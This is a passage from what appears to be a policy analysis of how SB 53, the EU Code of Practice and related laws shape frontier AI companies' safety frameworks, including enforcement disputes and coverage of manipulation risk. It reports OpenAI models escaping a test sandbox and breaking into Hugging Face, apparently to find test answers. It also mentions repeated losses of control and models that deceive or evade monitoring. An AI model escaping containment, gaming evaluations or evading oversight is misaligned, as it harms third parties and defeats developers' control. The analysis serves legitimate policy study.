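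ARI also complained that a company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it doesn't think the risk is important. Even if a company finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use, SB 53 doesn't require it to reduce the risk. ARI wanted a federal law that lets agencies set minimum standards, adds outside verification and gives federal experts emergency powers. It was less worried about California's law going out of date, since the state legislature can amend it much more easily than Congress can amend a federal one.

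The text of SB 53 supports most of this, although a developer that left out any of the ten required topics would violate the law. ARI's two main complaints also reinforce each other. As with the Illinois audit, verification is of little use if developers make few firm commitments in their frameworks, and verification alone might give them another reason to write vaguely.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more favourable to the law. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. Even so, it lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes in implementing the law, and says the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The report is more hopeful than ARI about what California can still build, but agrees that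 the state has yet to build much of the verification.

### Reasons to write more than the minimum

The first reply to ARI is that SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company that does almost nothing to manage the risk therefore can't claim to do more, and few companies would want to publish that they do almost nothing. But the prohibition doesn't help much with carefully worded statements such as "we consider a range of evidence," which can be true even if the company considered very little.

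The transparency report adds a little more pressure. For each new model, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. But the company's own framework sets those assessments, so a thin framework is likely to produce a thin report. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* asks whether the reports will contain meaningful information or "drift toward boilerplate".

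Whistleblowers could supply some of the missing verification. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on the investigation.

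These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Other employees still have California's general protection for reporting violations of the law. But an engineer can recognise a breach of the 200-hour promise much more easily than a breach of a promise to act appropriately. Vague wording therefore also makes whistleblowers less useful, except when they report the danger itself.

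The EU Code is a more serious obstacle to vague writing because it requires measurable risk tiers. A framework that only promises appropriate safeguards would probably fail it, so a developer that has signed the Code needs precise wording somewhere. But the documents are easy to divide, so the developer has reason to be precise with the AI Office under the Code and, because of SB 53, to keep that precision out of its public framework.

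Customers and investors also read these documents. Brookings suggests that they may come to routinely expect risk assessments and governance procedures in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions. This resembles Winter's reply to Cary, that investors penalise companies for choosing bad law. But Winter was writing about harm to investors. Much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who were neither customers nor shareholders of the developer, so this pressure is likely to be weaker for frontier AI than it was for company charters.

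OpenAI's recent lobbying doesn't fit a simple race to the bottom either. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against a year before. OpenAI wanted the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It made the request a month after its models had broken into another company's systems.

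Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties might be needed but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI said it had already spent heavily on similar measures. A company in that position loses less from a strict rule that also binds its competitors than from a strict promise that binds only itself. The request is good evidence that OpenAI would accept some stricter laws, but we can infer little from it about whether OpenAI would voluntarily write a stricter framework.

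### Complaints and enforcement up to December 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The group claimed that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place, and that SB 53 had made OpenAI's promise to do so legally binding.

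OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk accompanied long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had not found that ability in the model. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report released with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

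Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan describes public allegations rather than a formal complaint to the state, and no ruling or penalty over this release appears to have followed.

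This dispute closely resembles the invented example. To win, the state would have had to establish what the framework meant and, if OpenAI's reading was right, that the model had an ability for which no agreed test exists. OpenAI's ambiguous wording gave it a defence that a numerical threshold would not have. But the Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had linked a named risk level to particular safeguards. It would have had much less basis for accusing a company that had promised only to consider the evidence.

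The same group made another allegation in September, about OpenAI's Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so. A missing document is easier to prove than a missing safeguard because anyone can look for it, but this claim also remains an allegation. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern in which companies seem not to keep their commitments when these conflict with a release. The Midas Project campaigns on this issue, so its account is best treated as claims to check.

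The most serious incident so far did not lead to a report under SB 53. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safety filters switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes this kind of evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also says the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

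SB 53 is slightly less clear than these accounts suggest, and the state could perhaps argue that some of what happened was reportable. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in tests designed to bring it out, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law is still strong but that the work isn't finished.

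California has instead relied mainly on older and broader laws. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. It sued OpenAI on 16 November. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and asks for civil penalties and changes to OpenAI's business practices. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance and wants it to give up any profits from the practices at issue.

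The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws on its title page, but not SB 53. SB 53 may still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

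OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. The court has not yet ruled on the state's allegations.

If the suit succeeds, it will weaken the argument that vague promises are safe. The state says an assurance of robust monitoring was misleading because the facts were so different, even though the assurance contained no number. Companies may respond by monitoring their models better or by giving fewer assurances. The suit also shows that a company's statements can have legal consequences well beyond SB 53's fines, and the incentive matters only if they can.

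Europe has had less time to enforce its rules. By early December, four months after the AI Office gained the power to fine, it appears not to have publicly fined any frontier developer over its safety framework. The Office prefers to begin with private compliance discussions, so the lack of public fines doesn't mean it has found the frameworks adequate. A developer could rewrite a vague framework after such a discussion without the public seeing either version.

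## The case that laws and company practice shaped each other

The first two views take the laws as given and describe how companies respond, while a third explains where the laws came from. Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta argue for this third view in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They compare nine bills, codes and proposals and find that all of them call for a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks and some publication. They argue that the regimes developed together, a process they call coevolution, because much the same people and companies worked on all of them between late 2023 and 2025. They doubt that the EU exported the pattern.

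Coevolution weakens some of the evidence for both of the other views, but it doesn't rule out either. A company could help write a law and then, once the law applied, follow it everywhere or cut back to the legal minimum.

### The shared threshold, experts and companies

The most specific evidence is the training threshold of 10^26 operations, which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used in October 2023 to pick out the most capable models. California, New York and Illinois all use the same figure. Nothing in the science of AI makes 10^26 a natural cutoff, so the states almost certainly copied it. According to CSIS, the order also became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were working on their own rules for these models at about the same time. They chose a figure ten times lower, so at most they borrowed the method. A compute threshold also determines only which models a law covers,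 not what a framework should contain.

Several people who helped lead work on the EU Code also took part in other debates about AI rules. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, publicly supported SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and then chaired one of the Code's working groups. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after the veto. The title page of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Markus Anderljung among the vice-chairs for the safety chapter. Three years earlier, Anderljung and Siegmann had forecast a Brussels effect for parts of the AI Act.

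Many of them also worked together on the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-commissioned survey of the science. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list Bommasani and Scott Singer, who both co-wrote the California report, in the writing group.

This shows that ideas could easily pass between Brussels and Sacramento, but it doesn't show which ones did. Bommasani worked on a different chapter of the Code than the one on safety frameworks, and the California bill that Bengio supported never became law.

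The third link is the companies themselves. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their views to regulators in nearly every one of these processes, and Anthropic published a model law in 2025 while state legislators were debating theirs. Companies and their trade associations also pushed for cuts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes that legislators made to SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies therefore shaped the law both by supplying a model for it and by resisting parts of it, but only supplying a model fits the idea that legislators wrote good practice into law.

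The claim that no regime exported its rules is too strong. The same committee names the EU AI Act as one of three inspirations for SB 53, in a passage about which developers the bill should cover. Within the United States, New York moved towards California's finished text, a shift that CSIS itself describes as a possible "lock-in effect". CSIS was also writing for a federal government hostile to state AI laws, and its conclusion urges that government not to see them as imported European rules. CSIS therefore had some reason to play down Europe's influence.

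### From voluntary policies to law

The order of events is stronger evidence of coevolution than the overlap in people. METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. From early on, supporters hoped these policies would lead to laws. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes Karnofsky's argument for "if-then commitments", under which a company promises certain safeguards if a model gains a certain ability. Karnofsky thought voluntary versions could serve as prototypes for regulation.

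The Seoul commitments followed in May 2024. CSIS thinks the text probably came out of several rounds of negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) came out in August 2024, three months before the first draft of the EU Code and more than a year before SB 53 became law. It covered only three policies, but it already described all the main elements that METR tracks today. The December 2025 edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counts nine elements across the twelve policies. The table lists those counts beside the ten topics in SB 53.

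| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 | Counterpart in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | Yes |
| Accountability inside or outside the company | 12 | Yes |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | Yes |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Partly: review before release or extensive in-house use |
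| Conditions for halting release | 9 | No: requires a review but no stopping rule |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | No |

The five elements with a clear counterpart in SB 53 appear in an average of 11.2 policies, and the three without one appear in an average of 8. One would expect this pattern if California had written into law what nearly every company already did, but also if companies had resisted the harder parts. The EU Code has a counterpart for all nine elements.

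These counts record whether a policy includes an element, not how much that element commits the company to. xAI's policy requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds and defends them as more flexible. METR counts both policies as having thresholds, though only xAI's is easy to enforce.

California's legislators were open about building on company practice. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Senator Scott Wiener's press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* states that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Anthropic told legislators in a letter of support that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. Both had an interest in describing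 the bill this way, Wiener to make his bill sound modest and Anthropic to get a law that matched its habits. But METR's 2024 survey, which predates the bill, supports their main point that developers had already adopted these practices.

A law that copies current practice might still matter. Anthropic also warned in its letter that without such a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. By preventing those cuts, the law might have a large effect, but comparing documents would not reveal it because the documents would stay the same.

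Both regimes also stay tied to company practice after they take effect. SB 53 makes developers describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and signatories of the EU Code promise a "state-of-the-art" framework. If several companies start doing something new, a regulator can ask the others why they don't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that when a company publishes detailed thresholds, it gives others evidence against the claim that such commitments are impractical.

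### METR's example framework

METR has also written a framework that any developer can copy. An early version drew on the third draft of the EU Code, and METR revised it in August 2025 to follow the final Code. The November 2025 version, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), added SB 53 and is meant to "meet or exceed" the requirements of both the Code and SB 53. A key shows which text comes from the Code or the AI Act, which comes from SB 53, and which comes directly from neither, such as suggested methods and best practices.

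The example covers the Code's four named risks and gives sample wording for each step. For cyberattacks, a model reaches one tier in the August version if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that can stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities. The November version adds a log of changes and a section on reporting risks from in-house use, which SB 53 requires.

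The November version is more a guide to compliance than a statement of what METR considers safe. METR warns that the text may not fully comply with either regime. It also says that it doesn't believe the text reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that it wouldn't recommend the text without the legal requirements.

METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, belongs to a California cybersecurity task force, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If two companies' frameworks share a structure or a phrase, both may have taken it from METR. The template shows that one document can plausibly serve both regimes, so a company that writes two probably has another reason, such as limiting what California can enforce.

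### What similar documents can prove

If a developer's California framework has a chapter on protecting model weights, the chapter would probably be there even without the EU Code and SB 53, which both require one. Of the 12 policies METR examined, 11 covered the subject, and METR had already found it in the policies of 2024. The chapter therefore doesn't show whether mandates converge on the strictest or the weakest rule, though one side could count it as a success for the strictest rule and the other could say the company did only the minimum that every binding regime requires.

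The same is true of most of what the regimes share. Better evidence has to come from changes that company practice alone would not have produced, and there are three ways to look for them.

One test is whether a framework changed shortly before a legal deadline. The date alone proves little, because companies revise these documents often. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. About a third of that year fell within the 60 days before the EU duties began on 2 August 2025 or the 60 days before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. If each of the 12 companies had made one revision on a random day in 2025, about four of the revisions would have fallen in those periods.

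To be evidence of a law's influence, a change therefore has to match what the law newly required. Anthropic published its compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect, but the company says that much of it grew out of practices it had followed for years. The framework's tiers for cyberattacks are stronger evidence, because Anthropic's voluntary policy had listed cyberattacks as a subject for further study, with no threshold. This test can also miss real effects, because the first draft of the EU Code appeared in November 2024 and a company could have adapted to it long before the deadline.

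Another test is to look for an element that no company had until a mandate included it. The Code's forecast of when a company will reach its next risk tier is a good candidate, since METR's nine elements include nothing like it. California's duty to report dangerous deception by a model, which Wiener's office called a world first, is another. The strictest-rule view gains real support if such an element then appears where no law requires it, while the weakest-rule view gains it if the element appears only in the paperwork for one regulator. METR lists only common elements, so someone would have to read the older policies in full to be sure that no company had the idea first.

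The last test compares companies that accepted a mandate with companies that did not. Only the EU Code allows this, because developers can't opt out of a statute. Meta refused to sign and can be compared with the signatories, which include Amazon and Microsoft. It is better to compare how much each group changed than to compare their practices directly, because companies that already did most of what the Code requires had less reason to refuse it.

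Suppose two of six signatories covered manipulation before the Code and five did afterwards, while among four other companies the number rose from one to two. Coverage would have risen by 50 percentage points among signatories and by 25 among the others, and signing might explain the 25-point difference. But if one more of the four had added the subject, the difference would disappear. With so few frontier developers, this test can't be conclusive. Companies that refuse the Code must also still comply with the AI Act if they sell in Europe, which would make the two groups more alike.

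### Mandates that went further than practice

The obvious objection to coevolution is that some mandates required things companies weren't doing. The EU Code requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation, but only two of the twelve policies in METR's December 2025 survey, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, covered it. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, searched company documents for passages that matched the Code's measures. CSIS cites their work as evidence of close alignment, but they found fewer than three relevant passages for some measures. Illinois went further by requiring a yearly independent audit, which California had considered and dropped.

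Defenders of coevolution can reply that these ideas had precedents too. Two companies still count as a precedent, and persuasion was a known concern among developers before the Code was final. Outside review also existed before Illinois acted. In March 2026, about four months before the governor signed SB 315, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. That month it also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

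This reply works better for manipulation than for audits. The Code required all signatories to consider manipulation, which a few developers had already done, as one would expect if law and practice developed together. Illinois's compulsory audits check compliance with the law, whereas METR's voluntary reviews examined particular safety claims at one company. Illinois legislators may well have drawn on years of debate about audits, but they weren't copying an established industry practice.

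CSIS largely accepts that the agreement has limits. It finds that the regimes agree on how to govern a model but differ on which models, risks and harms to cover, with the EU covering more of each than any American state. Coevolution therefore explains the regimes' shared core well but accounts poorly for their treatment of manipulation and audits.

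## Whether frameworks cover every risk that any mandate names

If developers followed the strictest rule everywhere, their frameworks would cover every risk that any mandate names. Harmful manipulation is the best risk to check, because the EU Code requires signatories to assess it and SB 53 never mentions it. A developer can leave it out of the framework it publishes for California without breaking any law. The EU Code and SB 53 also differ on human-directed cyberattacks, but that difference is less revealing because most developers already tracked that risk before either text was final.

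### One document for two laws

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The document is about 20 pages long and serves as both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI prepares under the EU Code. The company has kept its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

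SB 53 regulates "catastrophic" risks and the AI Act regulates "systemic" ones, but OpenAI uses "systemic" for both. Its definition includes California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident, but only as examples of severe harm. OpenAI also lists the four risks named in the EU Code: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its examples of manipulation include influence operations and election interference, and it puts the autonomous crimes from SB 53 under loss of control.

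Judging by its headings, OpenAI's framework covers every risk that either law names. A few of its clauses apply only in Europe, but the manipulation category has no such limit. The framework that California requires therefore also covers manipulation, a risk that only the EU asked OpenAI to assess.

That counts against the weakest-rule view, which predicts that a developer would include such a category only in its paperwork for the AI Office. But California may not be able to enforce anything OpenAI says about manipulation. OpenAI says the document's role under SB 53 is to cover catastrophic risks as that law defines them, so it could argue in court that the law doesn't apply to what the document says about manipulation.

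### A category without tiers

OpenAI sets three capability tiers for each of the other three risks. In the first cyber tier, a model offers little more than public resources do, or gives material help with known methods of attack. In the second, it removes a bottleneck for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In the third, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

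The CBRN tiers rise from minor help, to helping a novice make a known biological or chemical threat, to helping an expert develop a dangerous new one. The loss-of-control tiers rise from a model that deceives only when heavily prompted to one that evades human control in ways that monitoring can't reliably detect.

OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. Under that heading it writes only that its approach "remains exploratory", that it may change substantially, and that monitoring after release may be a better answer than testing before it. OpenAI also applies the word "exploratory" to most of its loss-of-control tiers, but unlike the manipulation entry, those tiers describe abilities that someone could test for.

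The gap affects release decisions. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and that it judges acceptability by reviewing the tiers for each category. It also says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks. It has no tier for manipulation and reports no such estimate, so it is hard to see what finding about manipulation would stop a release.

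The entry also seems to fall short of the Code, which requires measurable tiers for all four named risks. The version that goes to the AI Office may contain more than the public summary, but it probably doesn't include a finished set of tiers, because OpenAI says publicly that it is still in the early stages of developing a way to assess manipulation.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring is plausible for influence operations, which need fake accounts, an audience and time. A test before release has none of these. But monitoring catches a campaign only after it has started. Under the Code, a company has to decide whether the risk is acceptable before it puts the model on the market, and it can still monitor for campaigns afterwards.

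Research by Google DeepMind (2026) suggests that testing for manipulation is at least possible. In its experiments, researchers first record what participants believe, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group gets no AI, one talks to a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, and one talks to a model without that steering. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again and look for changes in behaviour. They track efficacy (how well manipulation works) separately from propensity (how readily the model attempts it).

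A company could turn a result like that into a tier. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 percent of people without AI changed their minds on some question, and 35 percent did after talking to the model. The model's effect would be 15 percentage points, and a company could promise extra safeguards above, say, 10. Choosing the threshold would be hard because nobody knows how a shift in a paid experiment translates into a shift in an election. But that difficulty doesn't explain the lack of a provisional one, particularly when OpenAI has published provisional tiers for loss of control.

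Tiers can also leave gaps within a category. OpenAI's two upper CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, although both laws also name radiological and nuclear ones. OpenAI explains that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The category headings therefore overstate coverage, even for risks that every binding regime names.

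### When each company added manipulation

An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk category, but the April 2025 update removed it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of the nonprofit's grading of AI companies, lists the risks that remained. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and marked other subjects, including long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks, for further research. Persuasion is in neither group. The April 2025 version was still current in June 2026.

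OpenAI therefore removed the subject from the policy it fully controls and, 13 months later, put it in a document written to meet legal requirements. The Preparedness Framework seems to have been the document that bound OpenAI in California in early 2026, since the Midas Project accused the company that February of violating SB 53 by breaking the framework. California's law alone evidently hadn't led OpenAI to restore the category.

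Anthropic similarly acknowledged in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but, according to the Future of Life Institute, left persuasion out of its commitments because it considered the ability too poorly understood. That August, Anthropic had thresholds only for CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research, and it studied election integrity separately.

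Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced the Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. The announcement listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, but not manipulation. By 23 July 2026, Anthropic was describing the same framework in almost the same sentence, with "harmful manipulation" added.

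The exact date of the change is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists March 2026 as the framework's latest revision as of early June, so March is the most likely date, though Anthropic could have revised it again before late July. The December framework might also have covered manipulation even though the announcement didn't mention it. In each case, Anthropic added the category after the Code became final in July 2025, the month Anthropic said it intended to sign it.

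Anthropic may have gone further than OpenAI. It says its framework has a tiered system for "these risk categories", which now include manipulation. But the same sentence appeared in the December announcement, before the list included manipulation, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic has written tiers for the new category.

Google DeepMind moved first among these companies. It published two versions of its voluntary policy, in May 2024 and February 2025, and announced a third on 22 September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The third introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* defines a critical capability level as one at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds mitigations. Google's definition of the manipulation level, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of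 models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts.

Google's change came seven weeks after the EU duties began. The company attributed the new version to collaboration with experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice, and its experiments show a research interest in the subject. The Code could still have influenced the timing. Google DeepMind called the level exploratory in March 2026, the same word OpenAI used two months later.

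Of the companies compared here, Google comes closest to what the strictest-rule view predicts. It put manipulation in its main safety policy, next to CBRN and cyber risks, while OpenAI and Anthropic put it only in their compliance frameworks. xAI also added the category in June 2026.

### Why the voluntary policies cover less

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance documents mostly cover more risks than their voluntary policies, although both companies say the voluntary policies are where they may go beyond the law. Anthropic's compliance document covers cyber offence, radiological and nuclear threats, and manipulation, which the thresholds in its voluntary policy do not. Those thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields such as AI development. The exception is automated research, which Anthropic names only for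 the voluntary policy.

The voluntary policies list fewer kinds of risk partly because they set a higher bar for harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted by Future of Life Institute, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's compliance framework starts at California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic says that its voluntary policy reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme cases, such as threats to human existence, and doesn't use the legal thresholds.

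The compliance frameworks include manipulation because companies wrote them for Europe as well. Anthropic says it uses its compliance framework to help meet requirements in California, New York and the EU. A lower threshold doesn't fully explain why manipulation is included, because California set the low figures and still left manipulation out.

Two leading developers had considered persuasion and left it out of their own policies, but then included manipulation in documents that the law requires. This counts against the view that the mandates merely wrote down what developers already did. The Code may have taken the idea of covering manipulation from earlier debates among developers, but in 2025 it went further than these two companies were willing to go on their own.

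### The developer that refused the Code

Meta, by comparison, refused to sign the EU Code, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* (2025). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, replaced an earlier framework that focused on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons. The new version adds loss of control, which both SB 53 and the Code name, but not harmful manipulation, which only the Code names.

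Meta also lists emerging risks that it thinks deserve research but cannot yet measure well: radiological and nuclear threats, machines such as drone swarms that act in the physical world, and further ways of losing control. Manipulation isn't on this list either, even though the list is meant for subjects too immature for firm thresholds.

Meta's third cyber outcome, large-scale fraud, comes close to covering political influence campaigns. In this kind of fraud, AI chooses victims, invents personalities, builds trust over long conversations and runs tens of thousands of realistic accounts. An influence campaign could use most of the same methods. But Meta measures this outcome in casualties and financial losses, so a campaign that changed an election without causing either would not count.

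The framework's criteria help explain the omission. Meta includes a risk only if all of these are true:

- it can trace a plausible path to the harm and simulate it
- the harm would be catastrophic
- nobody could cause it in the same way today without general-purpose AI
- the effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy

Slow damage to public debate would probably fail the last test, and governments have long run propaganda campaigns without AI. Meta says its other safety and integrity processes deal with serious harms that don't meet the criteria.

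These criteria make it easy to exclude manipulation, but they don't clearly rule it out. A stolen election can be very hard to reverse, and AI might allow a small group to run a campaign that once required a state. Meta also lists the gradual erosion of human oversight among its emerging risks, so slowness alone doesn't keep a subject off that list. Meta reports in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that it tested its Muse Spark model for ideological bias. That test measures whether the model itself leans one way, not whether someone could use it to manipulate voters.

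### Comparing the companies

The table lists the companies' documents and the risks they cover. The entries for Microsoft and Amazon describe the frameworks METR surveyed in December 2025, and either company may have changed its list since. Both lists are typical, as most frameworks concentrate on CBRN threats, cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

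| Company | EU Code | Document and date | Main risks covered | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, loss of control | Yes, without tiers |
| OpenAI | Signed | Preparedness Framework, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | No |
| Anthropic | Signed | Frontier Compliance Framework, as described 23 July 2026 | Cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control, manipulation | Yes |
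| Anthropic | Signed | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological, misaligned AI, automated research | No |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Yes, with a capability level |
| Microsoft | Signed | Frontier Governance Framework, as of December 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, advanced autonomy | No |
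| Amazon | Signed | Frontier Model Safety Framework, as of December 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, automated AI research | No |
| Meta | Refused | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 7 April 2026 | Chemical and biological, cyber, loss of control | No |

The Code also requires developers to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, but these lists show little sign of that search. OpenAI describes a broad search for risks and ends up with the same four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that only a minority of frameworks cover subjects such as large-scale unlawful discrimination or child sexual exploitation. A developer may search properly and find nothing else serious enough to include, but readers can't tell from the published lists whether that happened.

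Among the five companies with 2026 documents, the four that signed the Code (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) list manipulation, while Meta, which refused to sign, does not. This looks like an effect of signing, but with only five companies it could easily be chance. If signing made no difference and exactly one of the five left manipulation out, there would still be a one in five chance that the company was Meta.

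Adding companies weakens the pattern. NVIDIA was not among the Code's original signatories, but METR's December 2025 survey found that NVIDIA's policy covered manipulation. If Microsoft and Amazon still leave manipulation out, four of six signatories (67 percent) cover it, compared with one of two other companies (50 percent). Adding one more company outside the Code would remove the difference if that company covered manipulation and double it if not.

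Meta also differs from the signatories in ways that could explain the result without the Code. It runs some of the world's largest social networks and already has staff and procedures for dealing with influence operations, so it has less need to cover them in a document about AI models. A company that dislikes a European rule may also refuse both to sign it and to follow it, in which case not signing isn't the reason it doesn't follow the rule. Meta hasn't been isolated from European ideas either, since it promises to review the adequacy of its framework and its own adherence to it at least once a year, much as OpenAI does partly because of the Code.

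The changes within individual companies are better evidence. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework when no law required companies to cover it, then brought it back under the Code's term, "harmful manipulation", about nine weeks before the AI Office gained the power to fine. Anthropic judged persuasion too poorly understood to include in its voluntary policy but later added manipulation to its compliance framework. Either company could have taken the wording from METR's example framework, but METR took its list of risks from the Code.

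## Whether combined frameworks promise less

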